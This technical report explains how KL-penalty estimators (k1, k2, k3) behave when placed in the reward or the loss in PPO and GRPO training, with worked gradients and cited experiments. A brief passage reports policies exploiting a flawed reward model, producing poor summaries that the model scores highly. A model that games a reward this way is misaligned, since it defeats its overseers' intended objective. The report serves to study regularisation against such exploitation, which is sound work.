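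Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) give the same proof in *A Comedy of Estimators* and point out that it depends on the estimator. In general, a KL estimate needs both parts of the gradient, but for k1 the part that comes from differentiating the estimate vanishes.

The result was also checked on a toy model that generates sequences of zeros and ones. The model has only two parameters, so its true gradient can be computed. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, the bias from using k1 in the reward stayed low.

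The proof assumes that the samples come from the current policy, which is true only for the first gradient step on each batch. It also assumes that the advantages are computed from the sampled returns. When PPO uses a λ below 1, errors in the value model can bias the advantages, including the part that comes from the penalty.

### Token by token or in one lump

The formula above multiplies every token's score function by the whole of D(y). A program could implement it directly by subtracting β·D(y) from the last token's reward, next to the score. The per-token layout weights each token only by the log-ratios from its own position onward:

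∇KL_seq = E[ Σ_t (δ_t + δ_{t+1} + … + δ_T) ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ].

The two expected gradients are equal for the same reason that a policy gradient can use the return-to-go instead of the full return. Dropping the earlier log-ratios reduces noise and, as Tang and Munos note, removes almost half the terms.

Suppose a response has 100 tokens and the running example's distributions apply independently at every position. The last token's contribution to the gradient for the logit of token 1 then has an expected value of 0.152 under either scheme. With the average penalty subtracted as a baseline, the variance of this contribution is 0.036 when the penalty is subtracted at each token and 3.11 when the total is subtracted at the end, about 86 times as much. The two schemes give identical weights at the first token, so the difference grows along the response.

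A perfect value model would remove this extra noise, since the prefix determines the earlier log-ratios. But it would have to infer, from the text alone, the probabilities that two other models assigned to each earlier token. With per-token penalties, it only has to predict the penalties still to come. For training without a value model, Tang and Munos describe a baseline for the lump sum that takes less compute, which is the average total log-ratio of the other responses in the batch. This can correct for the overall level of the penalty but not for differences between positions.

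The lump sum also makes advantages rely more on the value model when λ is below 1. At λ = 0.95, a reward that arrives 50 tokens later enters a token's advantage with a weight of 0.95^50, or about 8%, and the value model has to account for the rest. The lump sum discounts even a token's own log-ratio in this way, while per-token penalties count it in full.

The reward model's score doesn't divide naturally among tokens, because the model scores only complete responses. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that this single reward at the end makes the advantages of a response's tokens highly correlated, often with the same sign, and makes the updates unstable.

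### What the value model has to learn

With penalties in the rewards, the correct value of a prefix is the expected score minus the expected cost of the remaining drift:

V(s_t) = E[ R | s_t ] − β · E[ KL_t + KL_{t+1} + … + KL_T | s_t ]

where KL_t is the token-level KL at position t. A model that predicts this correctly also centers the charges. Suppose the sampled token changes neither the expected score nor the expected later penalties. Its one-step error is then −β·(δ_t − KL_t), so the average charge cancels. In the running example with β = 0.1, the errors are −0.022 for token 1, +0.044 for token 2 and +0.242 for token 3.

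Stiennon and colleagues, InstructGPT and the reproduction by Huang and colleagues all initialize the value model as a copy of the reward model. The copy has been trained to predict scores but not penalties. This is harmless on the first batch, because the policy still equals the reference and every δ is zero. As the penalties grow, the value model has to learn them from the returns. Stiennon and colleagues' final 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a KL of 14 nats from its reference. With their β of 0.05, a correct prediction at the start of a summary would be 0.7 below the expected score.

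If the value model fails to learn this, the effect depends on λ. At λ = 1, the value model is only a baseline, so its errors add variance but no bias. At λ = 0.95, distant penalties reach a token almost entirely through the value model. If the value model ignores them, the token goes largely unpenalized for drift that it causes much later.

The size of those later penalties can differ greatly between tokens. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) splits a reasoning response into decisions to continue or stop and the text that follows each decision. In its analysis, the later penalty attributed to a decision to continue grows with the number of tokens written afterward, while the decision's own penalty stays about the size of one token's.

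Stiennon and colleagues also used separate parameters for the policy and the value model. This stops updates to the value model from partly destroying the pretrained policy early in training.

### How much drift a given β allows

β is a price, in units of reward per nat of KL. It doesn't cap the KL, and the policy drifts further whenever the extra score is worth more than the charge. Stiennon and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter policies from the same starting point against the same reward model. The KL ended at 3.8 nats with β = 0.10, 9.4 with 0.07 and 19.0 with 0.05. Halving the price thus multiplied the drift by five.

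In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the reward model scored some poor summaries too highly for the KL penalty to offset. With β = 0.05, two of their 1-billion-parameter runs reached KLs of about 50 and 85 nats, which means penalties of about 2.5 and 4.25 per summary. These runs still had a higher penalized reward than the others, so the optimizer had succeeded in increasing its objective. But a GPT model acting as judge preferred these runs' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

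The right β therefore depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05 with smaller reward models and 0.0325 with 70-billion-parameter ones, on the grounds that a better reward model is harder to exploit. The scale of the scores matters too, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the reward model's outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the reference model.

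### Negative log-ratios are bonuses

A token that has lower probability under the policy than under the reference has a negative δ, so subtracting the penalty raises its reward. The method needs this increase, though it may look like a mistake in a penalty.

The penalty term has two parts, since −β·δ = −β·log π + β·log π_ref. The first part, −β·log π, adds more reward for tokens that are less likely under the policy. Stiennon and colleagues describe it as an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration and discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer. The second part, β·log π_ref, subtracts more reward for tokens that are less likely under the reference. For token 3, the two parts before multiplying by β are +4.61 and −2.30, a net bonus of 2.30.

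The policy can't keep collecting the bonus by using the token more, because the bonus shrinks as the token's probability rises. For token 3, the bonus falls to 0.69 at a policy probability of 0.05 and to zero at 0.10, the reference probability. At 0.20 it becomes a penalty of 0.69. The reward therefore pushes the probability toward the reference from either side.

The gradient shows this directly. With the three logits as parameters, averaging δ times the score function gives, for logit i,

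∂KL / ∂(logit i) = π_i · (δ_i − KL).

In the running example, the gradient of the penalty is (0.152, −0.128, −0.024). Training moves against this gradient, so it lowers the logit of token 1, which the policy overuses, and raises the other two. Only the difference between δ_i and its average matters, so if δ_i were the same for every token, the penalty would have no effect on the choice between them.

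### Why k3 fails in the reward

k3 has the same average as k1 and often less variance, so it seems a natural replacement. As a number in a log it can be better, but as a reward it can push the policy away from the reference.

The rewards that the two estimates produce, before multiplying by β, are:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| π_ref | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
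| Reward with k1 | −0.336 | +0.322 | +2.303 |
| Reward with k3 | −0.051 | −0.058 | −6.697 |
| Penalty gradient with k1 | +0.152 | −0.128 | −0.024 |
| Penalty gradient with k3 | −0.048 | −0.018 | +0.066 |

Token 3 is a tenth as likely under the policy as under the reference. Subtracting k1 raises its reward by 2.30, while subtracting k3 lowers it by 6.70, the largest penalty of the three tokens. With k3, the expected update lowers the logit of token 3 and raises the other two, including that of token 1, which is already more likely under the policy than under the reference.

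The process also reinforces itself. Suppose the probability of token 3 falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and the other two tokens share the difference in proportion. Then r is 100 and the penalty for each appearance of token 3 rises about fourteenfold, to 94.4. This outweighs the token appearing only a tenth as often, so its entry in the penalty gradient grows from 0.066 to 0.094. As the token's probability approaches zero, the entry approaches the reference's probability, 0.10, so the gradient keeps pushing the probability down. With k1, the gradient has the correct sign at every stage, although its pull on very rare tokens is weak.

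The algebra identifies what k3 optimizes in place of the KL. Since k3 = δ + r − 1, the score-function gradient with k3 is the correct gradient plus the average of r·∇log π. Weighting by r turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference, and the average score function under the reference is −∇KL(π_ref‖π). Therefore

E[ k3 · ∇log π ] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

In the running example, the extra term is (−0.20, 0.11, 0.09), which is larger than the correct gradient and has the opposite sign in every entry. A program that puts k3 in the reward thus penalizes the reverse KL and rewards the forward KL with equal weight. The reverse KL minus the forward KL is 0 when the policy equals the reference, −0.071 in the running example, and −0.265 after the probability of token 3 drops to 0.001. This difference has no minimum, because the forward KL grows without limit as the policy's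 probability of a token goes to 0 while the reference's stays positive, but the reverse KL stays bounded.

The same holds for whole responses. Shah and colleagues derive the extra term at each position as a token-level forward KL, with prefixes sampled from the policy. A later token's r adds no bias to an earlier token's update, because r averages to 1 at every prefix. In their toy model, k3 in the reward had the largest gradient bias of the four combinations of estimator and placement they compared. Their language-model training runs with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried.

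Subtracting k3 from the reward does little to restrain small drifts. When δ is small, k3 is close to δ²/2, so a token the policy slightly overuses and one it slightly underuses get nearly the same penalty. For the close pair, with a policy of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and a reference of (0.45, 0.33, 0.22), the gradient for the first logit is 0.050 with k1 and 0.00017 with k3, about 300 times weaker. With k3, the policy can therefore move away from the reference almost freely, and once some tokens become much rarer than under the reference, the penalty makes them rarer still.

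Other estimators that discard the sign of the log-ratio have the same weakness. *DMoERM* (2024) describes a PPO recipe that subtracts half the squared log-ratio of the whole response from the reward. As written, this penalizes a response with a log-ratio of −3 as much as one with +3. The problem is specific to rewards, since differentiating k2 in the loss restores the sign.

### Relaxing the penalty where the reference is unsure

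Even with the correct sign, a uniform penalty can be misplaced. If the reference model makes a mistake, the penalty discourages correcting it as strongly as it discourages pointless drift. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this with an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They trained it to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out its working digit by digit, and then used reinforcement learning on longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise.

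Errors on a few tokens caused most failures. When the model copied a number longer than any it had trained on, it tended to close the list too early or skip a digit, and it never recovered from the error. Vassoyan and colleagues call the tokens where these errors occur critical tokens. They determine whether the answer is correct, and the pretrained model is much less certain about them than about the rest of its output.

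Despite the title, the method doesn't pick out critical tokens and exempt them. It multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight that depends on how certain the pretrained model was at that position:

weight = ( (H_max − H) / H_max )^k

where H is the entropy of the pretrained model's next-token distribution, H_max is the largest possible entropy, and k is an exponent, set to 150 in the main experiment. The base is 1 when the pretrained model is completely certain and 0 when it considers all tokens equally likely. With an exponent this large, the rule is close to a switch. In a three-token vocabulary with the remaining probability split evenly, the weight is 0.86 if the top token has probability 0.9999, 0.31 at 0.999, and about 0.0001 at 0.99.

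The weight depends only on the prefix and a frozen model, so the expected weighted log-ratio at each position is still the KL times a nonnegative constant. The same weights would therefore work on per-token rewards, and the unbiasedness proof would still hold. Vassoyan and colleagues instead put the penalty in the loss and estimated it with k2.

One experiment compared the weighted and standard penalties on a model trained to add numbers of up to seven digits. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 48.8% of sums of two eight-digit numbers. During fine-tuning on eight-digit sums, the weighted penalty clearly outperformed the standard one. The model's probability of writing the correct critical tokens rose and stayed high with the weighted penalty, but often fell back toward its starting level with the standard one, which is consistent with the standard penalty undoing what the model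 had learned from the reward.

In the sweep over exponents, values from 10 to 500 did only slightly better than the standard penalty when averaged over nine random seeds, with wide error margins. Performance began to decline at 1,000 and dropped sharply at 10,000. An exponent that large makes the weight tiny even where the pretrained model is nearly certain, so the drop suggests that the penalty on routine tokens was still helping.

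The method suits a task in which almost every token is predictable and the model is uncertain where it needs to change. In ordinary prose, a model is uncertain at many positions because several words would fit, and the same rule would lift the penalty there too. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also doesn't help where the pretrained model is confidently wrong. They tested it only with the small GPT-2 model on addition.

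## Adding the penalty to the loss

GRPO leaves the rewards alone and adds the penalty to the loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, write out the resulting objective. For a response of T tokens with advantage A, the loss to be minimized is

loss = (1/T) · Σ_t [ −min( w_t · A, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) + β · ( r_t − 1 − log r_t ) ]

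and the program averages it over the responses in the group. The first term in the brackets is PPO's clipped objective with the sign flipped. The second is β times k3.

The software differentiates the whole loss automatically, penalty included.

Gradient descent on k3 reduces a quantity other than the KL, even though k3 averages exactly to the KL.

### Two parts of the gradient

The parameters affect the average of a KL estimate in two ways. They change the value of the estimate at each token, and they change how often the policy samples each token. For an estimate k(a) at one position, the average is Σ_a π(a) k(a), and the product rule gives

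∇E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log π ].

The first term is the path-wise derivative, which holds the sampling frequencies fixed. The second is the score-function derivative, which holds the estimate fixed and accounts for the change in the frequencies.

Automatic differentiation can't pass through sampling. It treats the sampled tokens as given data and returns only the path-wise part of the gradient. That part is the whole gradient in ordinary supervised learning, but not in reinforcement learning, where the training data depend on the model.

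A penalty in the reward has the opposite limitation, since the program holds the estimate fixed and keeps only the score-function part. That is harmless for k1, whose path-wise part averages to zero, and harmful for k3. In the running example, with the three logits as parameters, the parts for k3 are:

| Gradient of k3 | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-wise part (k3 as loss) | 0.200 | −0.110 | −0.090 |
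| Score-function part (k3 in reward) | −0.048 | −0.018 | 0.066 |
| Sum (the true KL gradient) | 0.152 | −0.128 | −0.024 |

Training moves the logits in the direction opposite to these gradients, so both the path-wise part and the true gradient lower the logit of token 1, which the policy overuses, and raise the other two. But the path-wise part raises the logit of token 3 almost four times as much as the true gradient does.

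### What each estimate does as a loss

The reference is frozen, so an estimate depends on the parameters only through log π at the sampled token. By the chain rule, its gradient is the score function multiplied by the derivative of the estimate with respect to log π. Liu and colleagues use this to put both placements on one scale: any penalty in the loss acts on the policy through a single number per token. Since δ = log π − log π_ref and r = e^(−δ), the derivatives are

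- k1 = δ, which gives 1
- k2 = δ²/2, which gives δ
- k3 = e^(−δ) − 1 + δ, which gives 1 − e^(−δ) = 1 − r.

In the running example:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average gradient for the three logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 as loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) |
| k2 as loss | 0.336 | −0.322 | −2.303 | (0.152, −0.128, −0.024) |
| k3 as loss | 0.286 | −0.379 | −9 | (0.200, −0.110, −0.090) |

**k1 as loss** applies no penalty. The reference's log-probability is a constant, so it drops out when the software differentiates, leaving only the score function, which averages to zero. Adding β·k1 to the loss has the same effect as subtracting β from every token's advantage. The expected update stays the same, but its noise changes. A single-sample estimate of the k1 gradient for the first logit has a variance of 0.210 before multiplying by β². Liu and colleagues describe this as the reverse of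 subtracting a baseline.

**k2 as loss** gives the right gradient, although k2 is the only one of the three estimates with a biased value. Its coefficient is δ, the same coefficient that the token gets with k1 in the reward. In the running example, the average of k2 is 32% below the KL, and its full gradient, including the score-function part, would be (0.135, −0.136, 0.001). Following that gradient would slightly lower the logit of token 3, which is already too rare. Automatic differentiation drops the score-function part, and the remaining part is the gradient of the KL.

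Liu and colleagues treat a whole response as one action and prove that using k2 as a loss is equivalent to using k1 in the reward. If the program squares each token's log-ratio separately, as GRPO-style code does, the equivalence holds at each position, but the loss leaves out a token's effect on later tokens.

**k3 as loss** gives the gradient of the forward KL. The constant 1 in its coefficient averages away. What remains is the r term that spoiled k3 in the reward, now with the opposite sign:

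E[ (1 − r) ∇log π ] = −Σ_a π_ref(a) ∇log π(a) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

The last step holds because the rest of the forward KL, Σ_a π_ref(a) log π_ref(a), doesn't depend on the parameters. The middle expression is also the gradient of ordinary supervised training on tokens drawn from the reference. So, on average, GRPO's penalty trains the model to imitate the reference's next token. Tang and Munos reach the same result but use "reverse KL" for what this report calls the forward KL.

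The match with the forward KL holds for individual tokens, not for whole sequences. Tang and Munos, as well as Shah and colleagues, note that a sequence-level forward KL averages over prefixes sampled from the reference, while GRPO samples its prefixes from the policy. In the earlier two-token response, where the models differ at the second position only after token 1, the token-level forward KL is 0.191 wherever they differ. With prefixes from the policy, the total over both positions is 0.191 × 1.70 = 0.324, while the sequence-level forward KL is 0.191 × 1.50 = 0.286. Tang and Munos conclude that k3 as a token-level loss doesn't give even a partial gradient of any established sequence-level divergence.

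### Saturation and blow-up

The coefficients δ and 1 − r are nearly equal when the policy and the reference nearly agree. They separate quickly as the two move apart, and not in the same way on each side:

| π / π_ref | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ (k2 as loss) | 4.61 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.095 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −4.61 |
| 1 − r (k3 as loss) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.091 | −1 | −9 | −99 |

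When the policy gives a token a higher probability than the reference does, the k3 coefficient can't exceed 1. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and training has raised it to 0.5, the k2 coefficient is 8.5 and the k3 coefficient is 0.9998. The k3 coefficient would be almost the same if the reference probability were 0.01. Liu and colleagues expect this weak pull toward the reference to matter late in training, when the policy has raised many of its sampled tokens above their reference probabilities.

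When the policy gives a token much less probability than the reference does, the size of the k3 coefficient grows in proportion to r, while the size of δ grows only with the logarithm of r. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 1% and the policy gives it one in a million. If the token is sampled, its k3 coefficient is −9,999 and its k2 coefficient is −9.2. With the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the k3 penalty multiplies the token's score function by about 400. The advantage of a response in a group of 64 can't exceed 7.9, so this one token can outweigh the reward signal of many responses.

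The average pull on such a token stays bounded because the policy rarely samples it. For the token's own logit, the average gradient of k3 as loss is π − π_ref, which is never below −π_ref. Almost all of this gradient comes from the few samples in which the token appears. In the running example, the average gradient for the logit of token 3 is −0.090. In the 61% of 50-token batches that contain no token 3, it is about −0.0009. Each appearance of token 3 in a batch adds −0.178.

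The bursts make the gradient noisy. The variance of the k3 coefficient is the chi-square divergence, 0.909 in the example, which also made k3 noisier than k1 as an estimate of the value. A single-sample gradient for the first logit has a variance of 0.382 with k3 as the loss, about 15 times the 0.025 with k2. For the close pair, (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) against (0.45, 0.33, 0.22), both gradients have almost no noise. The coefficients there are (0.105, −0.095, −0.095) with k2 and (0.100, −0.100, −0.100) with k3.

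The difference between the two coefficients is a familiar quantity:

δ − (1 − r) = r − 1 − log r = k3.

So the k3 coefficient is lower than δ by the value of k3 at that token, and the two are equal only at r = 1. The two-part decomposition therefore holds for each sample as well as on average, since the path-wise coefficient, 1 − r, plus the score-function coefficient, k3, equals δ.

### The penalty comes from the control variate

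k3 is k1 plus the control variate r − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. As a loss, k1 contributes nothing on average, so the control variate must be doing all the work. Tang and Munos make this explicit by giving it an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = δ + λ (r − 1), with average loss gradient λ · ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

Every value of λ gives an unbiased estimate of the KL, but the regularizing effect of the loss is proportional to λ. It is zero at λ = 0, equal to GRPO's at λ = 1, and twice GRPO's at λ = 2. In the running example, the estimate has the lowest variance at λ = 0.34. Choosing that value to reduce variance would cut the strength of the penalty to about a third, even with β unchanged. A negative λ would push the policy away from the reference, although the estimate would still be unbiased.

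Zhang and colleagues interpret the extra term, r − 1, as a correction from the standard extension of the KL to quantities that need not sum to one. The correction is the difference in total mass, Σ_a π_ref(a) − Σ_a π(a), which equals the average of r − 1 over the policy's samples. In this reading, k3 is a natural estimate of an "unnormalized" KL. But softmax probabilities always sum to one, so the correction and its full gradient are always zero. The term affects training only because the program computes only part of that gradient.

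### Where the two penalties lead

Both KLs are zero only when the policy equals the reference, so either gradient would eventually bring the policy back if there were no reward. With a reward, the two penalties settle in different places. For a single choice among options, the best policy under the reverse KL is the reference multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. Under the forward KL, Tang and Munos give

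π_fwd(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( ν − R(y) )

where ν is a constant larger than the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. The condition behind the formula is that R(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) must be the same for every option, since otherwise moving probability from one to another would improve the objective.

Suppose again that token 2 of the running example earns reward 1 and the others earn 0:

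| β | Best policy, reverse KL | Best policy, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.296, 0.644, 0.059) | (0.306, 0.632, 0.061) |
| 0.2 | (0.008, 0.990, 0.002) | (0.092, 0.890, 0.018) |
| 0.04 | (0.000, 1.000, 0.000) | (0.020, 0.976, 0.004) |

With a heavy penalty, the reverse and forward KL give nearly the same policy. With β = 0.04, the unrewarded tokens keep a total probability of about 2 in 100 billion under the reverse KL and 2.4% under the forward KL. The forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of any token the reference can produce approaches zero, so it preserves some variety even when β is small.

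The forward KL allows much larger increases in the probability of tokens that the reference rarely generates. Suppose the rewarded token has a reference probability of only 0.001, and β = 0.2. The reverse KL limits its probability to 13%, while the forward KL lets it rise to 80%. If the reward is a learned model whose mistakes favor text that the reference almost never generates, the forward KL is the weaker safeguard against the problem the penalty was introduced to prevent.

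These formulas apply to a single choice among fixed options. They are only a guide for GRPO on whole responses, because the per-token gradients don't add up to the gradient of a sequence-level forward KL.

### Tang and Munos's bandit tests

Tang and Munos checked the gradients on a bandit, a one-step problem in which the policy picks one option and receives its reward. They reused the setup from their test of the value estimates. It has only 100 options, so they could compute the exact gradient for comparison.

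They first measured the distance between each sampled gradient and the exact one as the number of samples grew. The correct estimate, with coefficient δ, kept getting closer. When they used k1 and k3 as losses, the errors leveled off, because more samples can't remove a bias.

Another test used no reward. The policy started far from the reference and was updated with each gradient estimate, usually from four samples per step. The correct estimate reduced the KL, as expected. Using k3 as the loss also reduced it, but more slowly. Using k1 as the loss increased the KL, which Tang and Munos attribute to the noise moving the logits at random.

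The last test added a reward for each option, drawn from a normal distribution, and started the policy at the reference. All versions used the same estimate of the reward gradient, so they differed only in the penalty. Tang and Munos tracked KL(π‖π_opt), where π_opt is the best policy under the reverse-KL objective. That objective equals a constant minus β times this KL, so a lower KL means a higher objective. The correct estimate lowered the KL, and ended closer to π_opt with 16 or 64 samples per step than with 4. Neither k1 nor k3 as loss improved on it.

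They then compared the k3 run with the forward-KL optimum. As the number of samples increased, the policy moved closer to that optimum, while its distance from π_opt stopped falling. So k3 as a loss converged to the forward-KL optimum, which solves a different problem. The experiment confirms the derivation, but it can't show that the forward-KL optimum is worse, because the rewards were random numbers and the standard of comparison was the reverse-KL objective itself.

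### Ways to get the reverse-KL gradient

The simplest correction is to replace k3 with k2 in the loss, which takes one line of code. According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs that periodically resets the reference model, uses this form. Because k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, a program that trains with it should still log k1 or k3.

A second form writes the policy gradient out by hand. Let fixed(·) mark a number through which no gradient flows. The term

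fixed(δ) · log π

has the gradient δ·∇log π, the same as k2. Its value means nothing as a KL, and its sign is easy to get wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual reinforcement learning loss carries a minus sign because it maximizes a reward. The penalty needs a plus sign, since the aim is to reduce it.

Zhang and Ba wanted one expression with both the right value and the right gradient. They multiply the estimate by

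ρ = π / fixed(π)

which always equals 1 but has the gradient ∇log π. By the product rule, the gradient of ρ·k3 is the path-wise part of k3 plus k3 times the score function. The coefficient is therefore (1 − r) + k3 = δ. Zhang and Ba call this form K3++. A simpler one, K4, is ρ·fixed(δ), which has the value of k1 and again the coefficient δ. k2, the hand-written term, K3++ and K4 thus give identical updates for every sample, and only the number on the screen differs.

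| Term added to the loss | Its value | Coefficient on the score function |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | δ | 1 |
| k2 | δ²/2 | δ |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 1 − r |
| fixed(δ) · log π | not a KL estimate | δ |
| K3++ = ρ · k3 | r − 1 − log r | δ |
| K4 = ρ · fixed(δ) | δ | δ |
| K5 = fixed(r) · log r + log ρ | r log r | 1 − r |

K5 is for programmers who deliberately want to minimize the forward KL. Its gradient is the same as that of k3 used as a loss, and its value averages to the forward KL, so the logged value estimates the quantity that training reduces. The single-sample values are noisy. In the running example they are −0.240, 0.444 and 23.0, with an average of 0.191.

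An importance weight can have the same effect as ρ. Zhang and colleagues' main criticism of GRPO's penalty is that it lacks this weight, which makes it wrong for stale samples. On the first update, the weight and ρ both equal 1 and have the same gradient. Differentiating through the weight therefore changes the penalty's gradient from forward KL to reverse KL, while treating the weight as a constant leaves it as forward KL. Zhang and Ba recommend the constant weight, so that correcting for stale samples and choosing the KL direction remain separate decisions.

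Shah and colleagues propose putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss. The reward then supplies the score-function part of the gradient and the loss supplies the path-wise part, which together give the correct gradient for any unbiased estimate. With k3, the two coefficients add up to δ at the token's own position. With k1, they add up to 1 + δ, which is correct on average but noisier. Using the estimate in both places worked better than k3 in the loss alone in their training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model. The two parts need the same β and the same scale, but normalizing the rewards rescales only the reward part.

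Summing over the vocabulary avoids the problem at each position. The formula Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) contains the probabilities explicitly, so automatic differentiation includes both the log-ratio and the probabilities that weight it. Tang and Munos use this sum as their gold standard in the bandit tests.

The gradient of π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) is ∇π(a) (log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + 1). The "+ 1" terms cancel when summed over the whole vocabulary, because the probabilities sum to one, but not when summed over only the k most likely tokens. There they add the gradient of those tokens' total probability, so training moves probability from the most likely tokens to the rest. In the running example with k = 1, Zhang and Ba's top-k estimate without its correction term has an average gradient of (0.362, −0.331, −0.031), more than twice the correct one for the first two logits. The correction term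 removes this extra gradient, but Zhang and Ba deliberately left it in for their more accurate reverse-KL runs to preserve randomness.

### Bounded penalties

If the worry is large updates rather than the exact objective, a program can use a coefficient with limits on both sides. Liu and colleagues derive one from the loss that they attribute to MiniMax-01, a language model from the Chinese company MiniMax. It penalizes half the sum of squared differences between the two probability distributions. Written as a policy gradient, its coefficient is

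π(a) − π_ref(a)

which always lies between −1 and 1. Neither a neglected token nor an overused one can produce an extreme update.

The drawback of the bounded form is that differences between small probabilities almost disappear. The coefficients in the running example are (0.20, −0.11, −0.09), and the average gradient for the logits is (0.065, −0.063, −0.002). Token 3, which the policy has made ten times rarer than the reference does, gets less than a tenth of the gradient it gets from the reverse KL. If a token's reference probability is 0.01, its coefficient can never fall below −0.01, even when the policy almost never samples it. Liu and colleagues recommend the bounded form when stability matters most, but it is a poor choice for preserving rare behavior.

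### A bug or a milder penalty

Tang and Munos call using k3 as a loss "a *bug* rather than a design". They argue that the penalty works by accident. GRPO's stated aim is to penalize the reverse KL, but the code doesn't follow its gradient, and the penalty's remaining effect comes from a term that was supposed to be optional.

Liu and colleagues accept the mathematics but are less critical. They treat 1 − r as a first-order approximation of δ that is good near r = 1, and say its weaker pull late in training may suit some uses. They still recommend k2 because the approximation fails badly for neglected tokens. Zhang and Ba defend forward KL more strongly. It beat plain reverse KL in their search-engine experiments, which they attribute to forward KL's tendency to cover everything the reference does.

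Using k3 as a loss doesn't implement the penalty in GRPO's objective, and there is no reason to expect a β tuned for one form to suit the other once the policy has moved far from the reference. This doesn't settle whether the forward KL is a worse regularizer. Compared with the penalty in the objective, it is milder toward tokens that the policy has come to favor and harsher toward tokens that the policy has dropped. With a program-checked reward that leaves little to exploit, keeping the reference's variety may matter more than restraining new habits. With a learned reward model, the cap of 1 on k3's coefficient is a weakness, which k2 avoids without extra computation.

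## Later tokens and reward normalization

Replacing k3 with k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient of the KL at each position, but not the gradient of the KL over the whole response. An early token also affects which prefixes come next, and the policy may have drifted much further from the reference after some prefixes than after others. A token-by-token loss leaves this effect out, even when it uses the exact sum over the vocabulary, because the prefixes are still sampled.

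PPO-style RLHF automatically accounts for a token's effect on later KL penalties, because a penalty in one token's reward also lowers the return of every token before it. GRPO has no per-token returns. Moving the penalty into the reward could fix this, but GRPO's group normalization interferes with that.

### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the policy and the reference both give each option probability 0.5. After A, the two models agree exactly, so the KL at the second position is 0. After B, it is 1 nat. The sequence-level KL is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 nats.

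At the first position δ = 0 and r = 1 for both tokens, so k2, k3 and the exact sum all have zero gradient there. But the sequence-level KL does depend on the first token. If q is the policy's probability of B, then

KL_seq = KL_first(q) + q · 1

where KL_first, the KL at the first position, is at its minimum of zero and has no slope. The derivative of q with respect to B's logit is q(1 − q) = 0.25, so the sequence-level gradient is 0.25 on B's logit and −0.25 on A's. Gradient descent makes B rarer, even though the policy already picks it exactly as often as the reference does.

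This can reverse the direction of training. Suppose responses that start with B earn 0.05 more reward on average, but the drift they require adds 0.1 to the penalty at β = 0.1. With the full gradient, the reward pushes B's logit up by 0.0125 and the penalty pushes it down by 0.025, so B becomes rarer. With a per-token loss, only the reward acts on the first token, so B becomes more common.

### The local part and the future part

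To derive the missing term, write the sequence-level KL as a sum over prefixes:

KL_seq = Σ_t Σ_s P_t(s) · KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s) )

where P_t(s) is the probability that the response has reached prefix s when the model samples token t. Both factors depend on the parameters. Differentiating the KL gives the token-level gradients. P_t(s) is a product of earlier token probabilities, so its gradient is P_t(s) times the sum of the earlier tokens' score functions. Collecting the terms by token gives

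∇KL_seq = E[ Σ_t ∇KL_t ] + E[ Σ_t (KL_{t+1} + … + KL_T) ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ].

*GR-OPD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the two parts local action matching and future state-visitation credit. A per-token loss with k2 estimates only the local part. PPO's per-token penalties give each token the return-to-go weight δ_t + δ_{t+1} + … + δ_T, which estimates both parts because δ averages to the KL at any given prefix.

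The estimate for later tokens needs only the right average value, while the estimate for the token's own position must also give the right gradient. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive the coefficient for a general penalty. For k3 it is

δ_t + k3_{t+1} + … + k3_T.

The token's own term is the plain log-ratio, and k3 appears only for the tokens after it.

The lump-sum estimate, which weights every token by the whole response's log-ratio D_i, also covers both parts. With the baseline that Tang and Munos take from the other responses, it becomes the leave-one-out form for n responses to one prompt:

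(1/n) · Σ_i ( D_i − average of D_j over j ≠ i ) · Σ_t ∇log π(y_{i,t} | s_{i,t}).

Leaving D_i out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. Including it would multiply the expected gradient by (n − 1)/n.

The baseline needs a few responses to be useful. In the two-token example, taking the penalty after B as exactly 1, the gradient for B's logit has these variances:

| Responses per prompt | No baseline | Leave-one-out |
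|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 0.0005 |

Tang and Munos say it is hard to find a useful baseline for each token, so they treat the return-to-go and the leave-one-out form as separate improvements.

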